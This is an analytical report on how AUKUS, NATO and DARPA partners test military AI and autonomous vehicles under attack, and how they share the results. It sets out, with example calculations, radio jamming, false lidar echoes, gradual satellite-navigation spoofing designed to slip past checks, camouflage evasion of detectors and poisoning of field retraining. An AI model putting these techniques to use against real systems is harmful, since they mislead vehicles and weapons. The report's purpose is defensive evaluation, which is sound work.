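The 2023 trial ran from 4 September to 5 October at the Cultana Training Area, according to a Dstl spokesperson cited in Savage's *AUKUS partners trial autonomous systems in Australia*. Britain brought two Vikings, six-wheeled robots that can each carry up to 750 kilograms. The United States brought a Jeep and two Ford Raptor pickup trucks with autonomy software developed by the US Army. The vehicles stood in for driverless missile launchers and for ground robots that support long-range strikes, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). The vehicles carried no weapons.

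The vehicles went on missions such as scouting a route while Australian scientists attacked them. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) lists three kinds of attack: electronic warfare, lasers, and attacks on position, navigation and timing. The testers wanted to know whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to one another. The governments have not described the equipment or the strength of the attacks, but the general principles of such attacks are well known.

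Electronic warfare against a ground robot consists mostly of jamming its radio links. In open ground, and with similar antennas, the ratio of noise to signal at the vehicle is roughly

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the friendly transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the vehicle. If the controller is 10 kilometres away and a jammer of equal power is 2 kilometres away, the noise arrives 25 times as strong as the signal. A vehicle that depends on a remote driver then has to stop. A more autonomous vehicle can carry on, but it loses any new orders and any warnings from the rest of the convoy, and its designers have to decide in advance whether it should continue, wait or turn back.

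Besides turning a camera's picture white, a laser can mislead a lidar, which calculates the distance to an object from the time a pulse takes to return:

distance = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the pulse and receiving the echo. If an attacker sends a false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real pulse left, the vehicle registers an object 15 metres ahead and may brake for it. The attacker has to get the timing right and keep the beam on a moving sensor, which is harder than dazzling a camera. Australia has not said which sensors its lasers were aimed at.

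Satellite navigation is easier to disturb because the signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and a timing error of 100 nanoseconds in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 30 metres. A vehicle will usually detect jamming, but it may miss a spoofed signal. Most autonomous vehicles also count their wheel turns and measure their own acceleration, so software can reject a sudden jump of 30 metres as impossible. An attacker could instead shift the position by half a metre every second, which looks more like ordinary error, and after a minute the vehicle would be 30 metres off course. A supply truck could then drive into a ditch, and a missile launcher could calculate its aim from the wrong position.

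### Were these attacks on AI?

The governments presented TORVICE as a test of AI, and Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, published in February 2024, refers to the resilience of "AUKUS AI and autonomy systems" under attack. But the attacks that the governments listed targeted the sensors and radio links that supply the AI with information. Even a perfectly trained model would receive the same false position or white picture. Nobody has reported that the Australian team used printed patterns against the vehicles' cameras, tampered with their training data or built an attack from knowledge of a model's parameters.

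One possible target for such attacks would have been "material classification", which Briggs named in 2016 as one of the improvements that would let the Jeep drive faster. Material classification means recognising what the ground is made of, so that the vehicle can tell grass it can cross from rock it should avoid. An evasion attack might use paint or scattered material to make bad ground look good. A test against that kind of attack would examine the learned part of the system, but the published design of TORVICE does not show that such a test took place.

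The trial could still have revealed a lot about the vehicles' software, which determines what they do after losing their satellite signal. A vehicle might drive in the wrong direction without detecting the error, detect that its wheel and receiver readings disagree, or switch to following landmarks. Rogers had expected resilience to come partly from better antennas and partly from "intelligent behaviors" of this kind. So TORVICE was an adversarial test of vehicles that contain AI, and the AI's response to bad information was one of the things it tested.

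The distinction affects who needs the results. A pattern that fools one detector may or may not fool another, but a false navigation signal works on any vehicle whose receiver accepts it, regardless of who trained the model. An ally checking whether a Cultana finding applied to its own trucks would therefore ask which receiver, antenna and radio the test vehicles used before asking about the autonomy software.

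### What the governments published about TORVICE

The dates, place, vehicles, types of attack and aim of TORVICE are public, which is more than anyone published about Jervis Bay. Some of these details came out slowly. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* (2024) noted that the official American statement did not specify the types of vehicle, and the full list came from Dstl's spokesperson.

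None of the three governments has released numerical results or described any fixes. The nearest thing to a figure is Dstl's statement that the vehicles "conducted a large number of missions". If the testers repeated each mission enough times with and without interference, they could have calculated how much each attack reduced the chance of success. Other useful measures would be the distance at which a jammer broke the link, how often a vehicle drove on with a false position, and how often a person had to take over. The stated purpose was to "identify and resolve vulnerabilities", but in February 2024 Dstl was still describing the improvements as future ones, writing that the outcomes "will improve" resilience.

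The clearest official reference to red-teaming is ambiguous. Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said that TORVICE built on an earlier AUKUS trial in Salisbury, England, in April 2023, and continued, "During this exercise, we performed rigorous red teaming of our autonomous and AI systems". She could have meant either trial. The Salisbury event was part of the AUKUS drone trials known as RAAIT. The attacks at Cultana fit her description whichever trial she meant, but her words are poor evidence that the testers there did anything beyond what the governments listed.

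The three partners must have learned different things, because the British and American teams could read their vehicles' internal logs, while the Australians knew exactly what they had transmitted and when. Explaining a failure requires comparing the two records, since a log that shows a sudden swerve does not show whether a laser, a false position or an animal caused it. The partners probably combined their records to some extent, as the trial would otherwise have taught them little. The governments have not said whether Australia also received the vehicles' software or the full logs.

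### The DARPA agreement with Britain and Canada

In September 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced its first three-party agreement, with the British and Canadian defence ministries (DARPA, 2024). Dstl leads for Britain and Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC) for Canada. The partners will collaborate on research, development, testing and evaluation in AI, cyber security, resilient systems and information protection. Australia and New Zealand are not part of the agreement.

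One of the partners' stated interests comes closer to adversarial testing of AI than anything published about Cultana. They want to define and create trustworthy AI systems, "even in the face of attacks by skilled, high-resource adversaries". A skilled opponent with a large budget can train a good substitute model, pay for thousands of queries and test physical patterns on real vehicles. A red team needs similar resources to test against such an opponent, which is a good reason to pool them. The partners also plan tools for certifying software quickly and test beds that simulate networks, where defensive AI can practise sorting and responding to threats.

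DARPA named one project as already under way, CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments). It trains AI to defend networks against persistent, well-organised intruders, which overlaps heavily with TTCP's CAGE challenges. Because CASTLE was running before the announcement, its results alone would not show what the agreement had added. Jaspinder Komal, the head of DRDC, said the agreement would "potentially enable a multitude of cooperative research projects", which describes a framework for later projects.

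Little of what the agreement has produced since then is public. Dudman and Bull mentioned it in November 2025 as background to their research, but they trained and tested their agents in TTCP's public environment. No published joint test of AI under attack appears to carry the agreement's name. Two years is not long for defence research, and some of the work may be secret, but for now the CAGE challenges offer more to outside developers who want to use allied tools.

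### The three routes compared

| What allies can share | TTCP, including the AI challenge | TORVICE in 2023 | DARPA agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Discussion of ethical use of AI at Jervis Bay; no published guidance from the event | None published | None published |
| Methods and tools | CAGE is public; methods from the adversarial stream are not | Australian attacks on allied vehicles; techniques not published | Tools for cyber defence and software certification planned |
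| Test sites and data | Australian naval base; simulated networks open to anyone | Australian training area | Shared simulated networks planned |
| Access to a system | Demonstrations; no report of one country attacking another's system | Australia attacked British and American vehicles | Not described |
| Findings | Participants normally have to share them; none published | The purpose of the trial; none published | None published |
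| Acceptance of results | None announced | None announced | None announced |

TORVICE stands out for the access it gave the attackers. For a month, Britain and the United States let Australia attack machines they had built, on ground that Australia knew better than they did. The access was still only from the outside. Australia could see whether a Viking stopped, but an attack on the vehicle's learned software, using full knowledge of it, would have required Britain to hand over much more. The vehicles were stand-ins for launchers, so any weakness the Australians found was in a test set-up rather than a weapon in service, which probably made the governments more willing to take part.

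TTCP's rules give it an advantage because its scientists know before they start who will own a result and who may see it, which matters when a test goes badly for someone. AUKUS has eased export licensing among its three members, but its governments have not published equivalent rules for the TORVICE results. The DARPA announcement does not cover ownership either.

The overlapping membership can make findings awkward to share. Dstl takes part in all three arrangements. Suppose that its scientists saw a Viking lose its way at Cultana and later discussed navigation with DRDC colleagues in Canada, which was not at the trial. Britain could probably disclose the Viking's behaviour, but the details of the signal that misled it would be Australia's to disclose. If the two countries had treated the finding as joint, Dstl might need Australian permission to mention it at all, even though Australia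 and Canada have been partners in TTCP since 1965. Canada could ask Australia directly through TTCP, but only if it knew about the finding.

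## Testing AI under opposition at coalition experiments

At Cultana, the scientists were allowed to attack the vehicles. Allies more often bring their AI to large experiments and exercises, where a target detector is one item among dozens or hundreds and most participants are trying to make the systems work together. AUKUS has run a series of these trials since 2023, called RAAIT (Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies). NATO holds two such events every year, one for command networks and one for defences against drones.

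### Experiments and formal tests

A formal test checks one system against a stated requirement, under conditions the testers set beforehand, and usually informs a decision on whether to buy the system. An experiment tries to find out whether a new tool or way of fighting makes a force more effective. Kass's *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* explains the method to military testers, who may know it less well than formal testing. The five TTCP countries also wrote a joint guide, GUIDEx, whose main volume is nearly 400 pages long, according to opanalytics.ca.

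To show that a new tool improved a force's performance, experimenters have to change the tool and keep everything else the same. That is hard at Project Convergence, the US Army's series of large experiments. More than 6,000 people from Australia, Canada, France, New Zealand, Britain and the United States took part in its fifth "capstone" event in 2025 (The Watch, 2026). Brigadier General Zachary Miller described the approach as "layering new technology, new capabilities, with a new way to organize". If the force then performs better, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the tool.

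Experiments also rarely have room for enough repeated trials. Suppose a drone's detector finds 80% of vehicles when nobody interferes and 60% when an opposing team disguises them. In ten flights of each kind, with one vehicle per flight, testers would expect it to find eight undisguised vehicles and six disguised ones, a gap that could easily arise by chance. They would need about 80 flights of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and few experiments could spare 160 flights for one detector.

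The organisers also have a reason to restrain the enemy. If a jammer shut down the network on the first morning, thousands of people would have travelled for nothing. A scripted event, in which the enemy lands on a certain beach at a certain time, lets everyone practise but shows little about how the AI would cope with an opponent who is trying to win.

*Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, lists demonstrations, experimentation and red-teaming as three separate forms of prototype evaluation. Prototypes that go into major programmes must still pass developmental and operational tests.

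### The RAAIT trials from 2023 to 2026

Officials from the three AUKUS governments watched the first RAAIT trial on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield on Salisbury Plain in England. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) claimed that retraining AI models while the drones were in the air and exchanging models between the three countries' aircraft were both world firsts. Naval Technology reports that a Challenger 2 tank, an Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an infantry fighting vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc, also took part, presumably for the drones to find.

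Retraining of this kind usually starts when a drone photographs a vehicle that its detector misses or mislabels. A person marks the vehicle in the pictures and labels it correctly. A computer adjusts the model's parameters until the model handles the new examples, and the team loads the new version onto the drone, or onto an ally's.

The allies could respond to an evasion attack, such as a painted pattern that hides trucks from a detector, by labelling pictures of the painted trucks and retraining the detector. RAAIT rehearsed this retraining, but the governments do not report that anyone tested it by disguising a vehicle and then changing the disguise once the model had learned it.

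Fast retraining gives an enemy another way to attack the model. The enemy could put out decoys for a hurried operator to mislabel as real vehicles, and the error would spread to all three countries with the model. The Five Eyes agencies advise a full evaluation of every new version, which is hard to do during a flight. The governments have not described the checks that the retrained models passed before they flew.

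| Trial | What the AI did | Opposition the governments describe |
|---|---|---|
| Upavon, England, April 2023 | Recognised vehicles from drones | Vehicles to find |
| Project Convergence Capstone 4, California, early 2024 | Detected ground targets for simulated strikes | Targets to find |
| Talisman Sabre, Australia, July 2025 | Helped air, land and sea drones to detect, disrupt and delay a landing | A landing force, with simulated strikes |
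| Army Warfighting Experiment, England, March 2026 | Searched woodland with up to six drones at once | Targets among trees |

The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes drones at Capstone 4 that let an operator "locate, disable and destroy" targets, but the Australian Department of Defence (2024) said the strikes were simulated. Several drones from each country shared airspace while a joint team retrained their models. Robert Hunjet, who led Australia's part, said the partners could "stretch the technology and test its true capability", but neither government published a detection rate or false alarm count. Defense Daily's *Officials Detail 'Monumental' Data Sharing Between Joint Force, Allies* (2024) reports that the US Army claimed a "monumental" improvement at Capstone 4, but the claim was about connecting sensors to weapons and passing data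 between services and allies.

The 2026 experiment came closest to a scored test. After near-continuous rain, the soldiers finished with "a series of assessed missions" to test the operators and the limits of the technology, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), which did not release the assessments. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) calls data sharing the biggest achievement, with a British server passing its swarm's data directly to American and Australian servers. The three countries took turns flying missions and pooled training images. Hing-Wah Kwok of DSTG praised the ability to retrain models in the field and "rapidly interchange" them.

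Pooling gives each country a detector that has seen more kinds of vehicle. In 2024 Kimberly Sablon of the Pentagon welcomed the fact that the partners no longer trained their AI solely on American operational data. But it can also give all three countries the same blind spot. Suppose that each drone in a swarm misses a given truck 20% of the time. If the misses were independent, all six drones would miss it with probability

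0.2⁶ ≈ 0.00006

or about once in 16,000 searches. If the drones carry the same model and the truck wears a pattern that defeats it, all six will probably miss it together, and the five extra drones add almost nothing. Testers could check for this by flying the swarm over the same disguised truck with one shared model and then with three national ones.

Nobody has described an opponent in RAAIT who was free to adapt, or an attack aimed at the AI. Sablon's remark about red-teaming might have referred to Upavon. If so, somebody did attack the systems there, and the governments left it out of their announcements. The partners seem to have seen one another's failures, at least in the shared models, because a joint team cannot retrain a model without looking at its errors. Some of the most useful sharing in AUKUS may happen when a few engineers correct labels together.

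### AUKUS turns to undersea drones

According to the UK government, the AUKUS defence ministers said in December 2023 that they intended to bring RAAIT into national programmes during 2024. In August 2024 the British still wrote that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". By January 2026 a growing number of experts were calling Pillar II a "solution in search of a problem" with too wide an agenda, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026).

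The ministers responded on 30 May 2026 by announcing Pillar II's first "signature project", to develop payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* (2026). The UK Ministry of Defence later announced in *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* that Britain will lead on three of the payloads, including a sonar and a sensor for finding submarines. The project does not include the drone detectors from Upavon and Salisbury Plain.

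At Talisman Sabre in 2025, the partners ran jointly developed AI algorithms for the first time on an Australian P-8A, a crewed patrol plane that hunts submarines. The algorithms used data from all three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* reports that they found submarines faster than human operators could alone. But a hostile crew would try to disguise its submarine's sound or release a decoy, and Australia has not reported testing the algorithms against either.

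### CWIX, where the systems have to connect

NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), held every June in Bydgoszcz, Poland, tests whether one country's systems can exchange information with another's and use it correctly. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which leads the exercise, the 2026 event drew more than 4,000 participants from 46 countries, who ran over 30,000 tests. They tested more than 600 systems, an average of roughly 50 tests each.

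In a typical case, one ally's radar detects an aircraft, and the report has to pass through several national and NATO systems and reach a commander's map with the right position and identity. Testers can send a known report in at one end and compare it with what comes out at the other, to find faults before an operation depends on the link.

AI is one of many kinds of software at NATO's CWIX exercise. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CWIX25 Delivers Digital Interoperability for NATO & Nations* (2025) names Maven Smart System NATO as one of several AI capabilities demonstrated in 2025. The system uses language models and other machine learning to improve commanders' situational awareness. Defence.hu (2026) lists AI and autonomous systems among the most important areas of the 2026 exercise.

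Neither NATO nor the host centre describes an opposing team that attacks these AI systems, and a connection test would not reveal their weaknesses. If an enemy pattern made a detector label a missile launcher as a bus, the test would still succeed as long as the detector sent "bus" in the correct format and every receiving system displayed it. Better connections would then spread the mistake to more headquarters.

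CWIX does much better on sharing failures because when a message from a Polish system arrives garbled on a Spanish one, both teams see it and neither can fix it alone. The UK government's *CWIX 2026* (2026) describes nations solving such problems together and recording the lessons immediately. But when a detector makes a mistake on its own camera feed, its owner can notice the mistake and not report it.

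### The counter-drone exercise

NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) runs the yearly Technical Interoperability Exercise (TIE) for defences against small drones. The 2026 edition ran from 11 to 22 May in the Netherlands. Forty companies from 11 allied countries, along with Ukraine and Australia, brought more than 60 commercial systems and 40 command programs, according to NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026).

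Some of these defences use machine learning to tell a drone from a bird or from another type of drone. European Security & Defence reported that NCIA's own prototype, ARTEMIS, has detected and classified drones this way at the exercise. An opponent could try to defeat such a classifier by altering a drone's shape or flight path, or by switching off its radio link if the classifier relies on radio signals.

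The exercise has flying targets, and IRIA's *NATO Allies and partners conduct counter-drone exercise* mentions "threat drones" among the systems tested live in 2024. The rules have limited what defenders could do against them. In 2023 gun systems aimed without firing and interceptor drones did not fly, according to Shephard Media's *NATO reveals details of C-UAS exercise*, though companies tested nets, jamming and cyber attacks on the drones. By 2026 NCIA was testing the potential use of interceptors against "enemy" drones.

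NCIA also measures performance, and its 2026 criteria were how steadily a system tracked a drone, how well its sensors fed the command software, how accurately it identified the target, and whether the whole chain from detection to engagement worked against representative threats. Identification accuracy is the criterion most directly relevant to AI. NCIA has announced the criteria but not the scores.

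*Airwayz OVERWATCH Earns NATO Certification & Leads Team BRAVO at TIE26* (Macey, 2026) gives a company's view of the contest. Four teams, each led by a firm, faced the same simulated raid. Airwayz led a team with equipment from 13 countries and afterwards received an NCIA certificate for connecting to 46 other systems. The company's chairman spoke of "a real threat", but the certificate covers connections, so an ally could not use it as evidence that the software recognises a disguised drone.

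Giving every team the same raid makes the comparison fair, but it prevents the attackers from using what they learned against the first team when they face the second. The threat does change between events because Ukrainian specialists bring recent experience. At a related NATO test in Romania, they helped keep the drone tactics current, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *NATO tests layered C-UAS architecture in Romania under Eastern Sentry*.

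The classifiers at TIE face some opposition because they have to find drones flown as the enemy, but NCIA has not reported attacks built to fool a particular classifier. Members of a mixed team would notice when a partner's sensor lost a drone, because it would vanish from their shared picture, but competing firms have less reason to explain to each other why it happened.

### Are these events only demonstrations?

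In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief for the Australian think tank ASPI, Bryce Barros argues that successful experiments do not by themselves deliver anything to soldiers. He would judge Pillar II by performance against agreed operational requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first fielding, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

*CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026), published by NATO's Joint Force Training Centre, quotes the centre's commander, Major General Bogdan Rycerski: "CWIX is not a demonstration – it is a working exercise." The centre, which hosts CWIX, calls it a controlled environment to "try-fail-fix and try again". Visitors do see demonstrations, and nearly 350 people visited on 24 June, but Allied Command Transformation admits that integration problems emerged in some systems, which a staged show would have hidden.

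The reply is convincing for CWIX, whose purpose is to make systems connect. A coalition that cannot pass a warning from one army to another has a serious problem whatever its AI can do. The reply is less convincing when governments use such events to support claims about AI in "contested" environments, as Australia did after Upavon, because connecting under friendly conditions is little evidence that a model will withstand an enemy.

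Learning from experiments is difficult even inside one country. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found limited awareness of the lessons from American command-and-control experiments and called overly restrictive classification a significant hindrance to sharing data. It recommended a mechanism for sharing lessons within the Pentagon. An Australian engineer seeking the same lessons must also get through foreign-disclosure rules.

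A large exercise can still let the opponent act more freely. Euronews (2025) reported that at REPMUS 2025, a maritime drone exercise in Portugal with navies from 24 countries, the allies split into red and blue teams and ran missions against each other, with Ukraine on the red team. TIE could keep its identical raid for scoring, then give the attackers a day to try whatever they liked against each team.

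Simulation could provide the repetition that field trials lack. For next year's Army Warfighting Experiment, the British Army plans to mix real drones with virtual ones to reach the swarm size a real battle might involve. If the Army added a virtual enemy, testers could run the same search hundreds of times and let the enemy change its disguise after each run. They would still have to test some disguises outdoors, as Woo and Lee did with their printed patterns.

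## NATO research groups on attacks against machine learning

Most of the systems at CWIX and the counter-drone exercise are products that somebody wants to connect or sell. Allied scientists also research attacks on AI in groups under NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). These groups work over years and publish some of their findings.

### From a proposal to a technical report

One of the STO's seven technical groups, the Information Systems Technology (IST) Panel, handles most research on attacks against AI. It deals with data processing, communications and cyber security. The panel explores a new subject by setting up an exploratory team, according to Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*, an article from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. The team needs the support of at least two member nations and lasts a year. Its members help the panel decide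 what to study next. If enough interest remains, the team can become a research task group, a more formal commitment of three years.

If Norway and the Netherlands wanted to know which paint schemes hide vehicles from drones, their scientists would first have to write a proposal and get the panel's approval. They would then spend a year finding out who else works on the problem, and three more years as a task group testing paint on a shared set of pictures. Their technical report might appear five years after the idea. By then the drones would carry different detectors, so a list of the paints that worked against the old ones would be much less useful, but a sound procedure for measuring how well paint works would probably still be useful.

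The panel's IST-163 task group on machine learning for cyber defence tried to identify the gaps between civilian products and military needs, according to NATO STO's *STO-TR-IST-163 Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense*. Scientists from many countries presented papers at the panel's IST-190 and IST-210 symposia.

Each nation decides which groups to join and which experts to send, and normally pays for their time. A government that wants NATO to study a subject therefore has to supply some of the people. Funding can also come from a sponsor at home. For example, one of MITRE's government sponsors supported a team on AI adoption that MITRE staff led for NATO in 2023. Allies with large defence laboratories therefore have far more influence over what the groups study than allies without them, regardless of the formal membership rules.

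### Who may read the results

Who can read the groups' work depends on how the STO releases it. NATO STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022), a review of the organisation's AI research from 2010 to 2021, is marked "NATO UNCLASSIFIED". This limits it to NATO, government agencies of NATO countries and their genuine contractors, plus anyone whom the STO's national coordinators approve. On a strict reading, an Australian defence scientist would need approval to see it, and so would a university researcher in Italy with no defence contract. However, someone has put a copy on a public document-sharing site.

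The STO also runs the NATO S&T Journal, whose call for a special issue on AI security makes authors responsible for clearing their papers for public release with their own authorities. The issue is to be free to read, under a licence that allows anyone to reuse the text for non-commercial purposes. An official who approves a paper therefore has to assume that Russia and China will read it.

This affects what scientists choose to write about. A paper that tests a published detector on open images, using an attack from a public toolbox, contains little that an official could object to. If the scientist instead tested the detector used on her country's reconnaissance drone, she would probably have to remove the numbers, the images and the drone's name, leaving little to publish. The public papers therefore give a biased picture of what NATO scientists work on.

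### The 2021 symposium and the measurement of robustness

In October 2021 the panel held the IST-190 symposium on AI in hybrid military operations, which combine armed force with means such as cyber attacks and disinformation. De Marchi, Sharp and colleagues (2021) won the Best Paper Award for *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*. They argued that many projects study how to manipulate machine learning systems, but too few study how to make them robust, meaning able to keep working when conditions change or someone interferes. They suggested that robust systems might need a fundamental change in how developers train, test and validate them, and possibly in later stages of the product's life.

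One explanation for the imbalance is that an attack is much easier to demonstrate than a defence. A researcher who wants to publish an attack needs to show only that it works on some model. A researcher who proposes a defence is making a claim about attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the NIST taxonomy records how often such claims have failed. De Marchi and colleagues may still have been right to ask for more work on robustness, but this history suggests that the shortage was more of defences that withstand new attacks than of attempts to build them.

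Before allies can compare defences, they have to measure robustness in the same way. Researchers use several measures, and the differences between them can make one result look like two. The most common is robust accuracy, the share of examples that a model gets right even when an attacker may make any change up to an agreed size:

robust accuracy = (number of examples that no change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε can spoil) / (number of examples)

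Testers cannot try every possible change to an input, so they run the best attacks they have and count the examples the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a laboratory tests an image classifier on 200 pictures of military vehicles, with the following invented results.

| Test | Right answers out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 180 | 90% |
| Attack A alone | 120 | 60% |
| Attack B alone | 110 | 55% |
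| Either attack, whichever works on each picture | 90 | 45% |
| Mathematical proof that no change within the limit works | 50 | 25% |

The laboratory should report 45%, not the average of the two attacks, because an enemy would use whichever attack worked. Testing with attack A alone would have given 60%. Even 45% may be too optimistic, because a third attack might spoil more pictures. The proof in the last row guarantees only 50 pictures, or 25%, though many of the rest may be safe too. The true figure therefore lies between 25% and 45%.

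A second laboratory might report the attack success rate, the share of previously correct answers that the attacks make wrong. Here that is 90 out of 180, or 50%. A reader comparing "45% robust accuracy" with "50% attack success" could easily conclude that the laboratories had tested different models.

Another measure is the smallest change that fools the model. If testers need to shift the pixels of five pictures by 2, 3, 6, 9 and 15 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, the median is 6. Anyone with the five numbers can work out the robust accuracy for any limit on the change. If the attacker may shift each pixel by up to 4 steps, the model still classifies three of the five pictures correctly, and if the limit is 8 steps, only two. These numbers are more useful to exchange than a single percentage, because allies can use each other's data even if they disagree about how large a change is realistic.

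The proofs have a drawback that matters a great deal to an army. One well-known method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the model's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives that answer for a share p of the copies, nobody can alter the answer with a change whose total size is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, and the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R comes to about 0.64. Now let an enemy lay out a printed sheet that fills a square of 50 by 50 pixels in the drone's picture. That covers 7,500 values, counting the three colours, and if the sheet changes each by 0.3 the total size is about 26, some 40 times more than the guarantee covers. The guarantee is correct, but it has no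 bearing on the printed sheets that Woo and Lee laid on cars. An ally that received the certificate without this explanation might take it as protection against camouflage.

None of these measures suits prompt injection, either. An enemy who plants an instruction in a message can write anything, so the limit ε has no obvious equivalent.

### The exploratory team on AI security

In 2022 Tien Pham of MITRE, a member at large of the IST Panel, helped propose two exploratory teams on AI. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed them, compared with the required minimum of two, and both teams started work in Paris in March 2023. Eric Bloedorn and Diane Kotras led the team on speeding up the adoption of AI. Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville led the team on threats to the AI that a coalition uses. All four leaders worked for MITRE at the time.

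The security team's plans came closer to joint adversarial testing than most of what NATO has announced. According to Trifiletti, its members were to share protected information on threats and vulnerabilities, improve defences, and develop "red-teaming capabilities and exercises". They would build on ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI that the Five Eyes agencies also refer their readers to.

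ATLAS began around 2020, when MITRE, Microsoft and about a dozen other companies drew up a table of threats to machine learning, as Liaghati told Brandi Vincent in DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance 'exploratory teams'*. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of what hackers do inside ordinary computer networks. ATLAS breaks an attack into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. By 2023 more than 80 organisations were taking part.

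Liaghati illustrated the approach with a fraud against the tax authority in Shanghai, in which two people stole $77 million over two and a half years by exploiting its facial recognition system. They obtained photographs of other people's faces, animated them, and fed the result to the system in place of live video from a phone's camera. In the catalogue's terms, the fraud is a chain of steps, from collecting the photographs to passing the identity check and taking the money. The facial recognition may have matched every face correctly. The authority's mistake was trusting that the pictures came from a live camera, so a red team that tested only the matching software would have missed the problem.

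The team planned to write a few NATO use cases in the same way, based on how NATO uses AI and on past attacks against companies and governments. For example, someone guarding a headquarters could check whether each step in the Shanghai fraud had an equivalent that would work at the gate. Countries can share this kind of list without revealing anything about a particular gate, because each can go through it on its own. Its usefulness depends on whether each country does that work and has competent people for it.

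The other MITRE team dealt with this second condition. Before an organisation takes up the latest tools, Bloedorn and Kotras ask whether it has policies, data, qualified staff and a budget for maintenance. Bloedorn admitted that these questions lack the appeal of the newest technology, but they affect what adversarial testing can achieve. For example, if a headquarters has no money to maintain a model, nobody will fix the weaknesses a red team finds.

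Liaghati also argued for testing because officers who don't understand an AI tool will probably go back to older methods they know and trust. The team wanted its work to help officers assess the risk. A model's robust accuracy is unlikely to help them much. They need findings about when the tool fails, for example near printed sheets or after a change of season.

### A protected way to report a weakness

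An early priority for the team was creating a safe way to report weaknesses. Liaghati told DefenseScoop that executives at Microsoft and Google had told her that when one company's red team found a serious flaw that probably affected the other, its staff could not simply call their counterparts and tell them. Her team was working on a way to share "protected threat intelligence", both for NATO and for the companies involved in ATLAS.

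The interview did not include the executives' reasons, but several are easy to imagine. A company that calls the other about a flaw may reveal its own trade secrets, alarm its customers, or create evidence that it knew about the flaw before it had a fix. An army has similar worries, but about an enemy rather than a competitor. If both companies sell to the same ministry, the ministry may also learn of the flaw after they both do.

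MITRE's proposed remedy was to collect reports from companies and governments, remove whatever identifies the source, and pass the rest to everyone. Trifiletti cites aviation as the precedent. American airlines and government bodies pool safety data in a partnership called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which she credits with dramatic improvements in safety.

Two differences between military AI and aviation weaken the comparison. First, removing an airline's name from a report protects the airline because many airlines fly the same aircraft. If only one ally has a drone that searches for submarines from a certain height, anyone who reads about a weakness in such a drone will know whose it is. To hide the owner, MITRE would have to delete the details another ally needs to reproduce the failure. Second, an opponent can use a leaked report of a military weakness the next day,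 whereas nobody reads airline safety reports to make airliners crash.

Anonymous reports would still work for weaknesses in shared components. If several allies build their detectors on the same open model, MITRE could warn them all that a given pattern defeats it without revealing which army found the weakness. The recipients can test the pattern on their own systems, so they don't need details about the ally that reported it.

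The team met often on Zoom and in person at least twice a year, and it was open to any government, military or company that wanted to take part. These arrangements were a sensible way to gather ideas in the first year, but they would have limited what members could tell each other. An official would be unlikely to report a secret weakness on a commercial video call in front of foreign companies. A smaller group with secure premises could have gone into more detail, but it would have excluded most of the firms that build the models.

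### What became of the team

The findings of the security and adoption teams were supposed to inform NATO's update of its AI strategy in 2023, and NATO issued the revised strategy in July 2024. Liaghati hoped her team would grow into a task group, but neither NATO nor MITRE appears to have announced that it did. No exercise or protected reporting system under the team's name seems to be public.

The IST Panel still held a symposium on the subject, IST-210 on AI Security and Assurance for Military Systems, in October 2025. It took place in McLean, Virginia, where MITRE has one of its two headquarters. Its title is close to the exploratory team's topic, "Securing and Assuring AI-enabled Systems". Kotras, who had co-led the team on adoption and has since moved to BCE Consulting, is a guest editor of the journal issue that follows from the symposium. The 2023 work therefore probably fed into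 the symposium, but the symposium does not prove that the panel has a task group on the subject.

### The 2025 symposium and its journal issue

The editors of the journal issue come from several of the institutions that test military AI elsewhere. Prithviraj Dasgupta of the US Naval Research Laboratory is the lead editor. The others besides Kotras are Simona Soare of Lancaster University in Britain, Mohamed Abdelazez of Canada's DRDC, which is a partner in the DARPA agreement, and Yori Kamphuis of TNO, the Dutch organisation whose scientists carried out poisoning attacks on detectors of military vehicles. Because some of the same laboratories belong to both NATO and other partnerships, methods can pass between them without a formal agreement.

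Only authors invited by the editors may submit. They must expand their symposium papers substantially, to around 20 pages, and the editors suggest adding new experiments, comparisons with other methods or robustness assessments. The editors also suggest ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to show which parts matter. An ablation study of a camouflage pattern might show that its effect comes mostly from its colours and very little from its shapes. An ally that cannot print the exact pattern could still use that information, and so could an enemy trying to make a better one.

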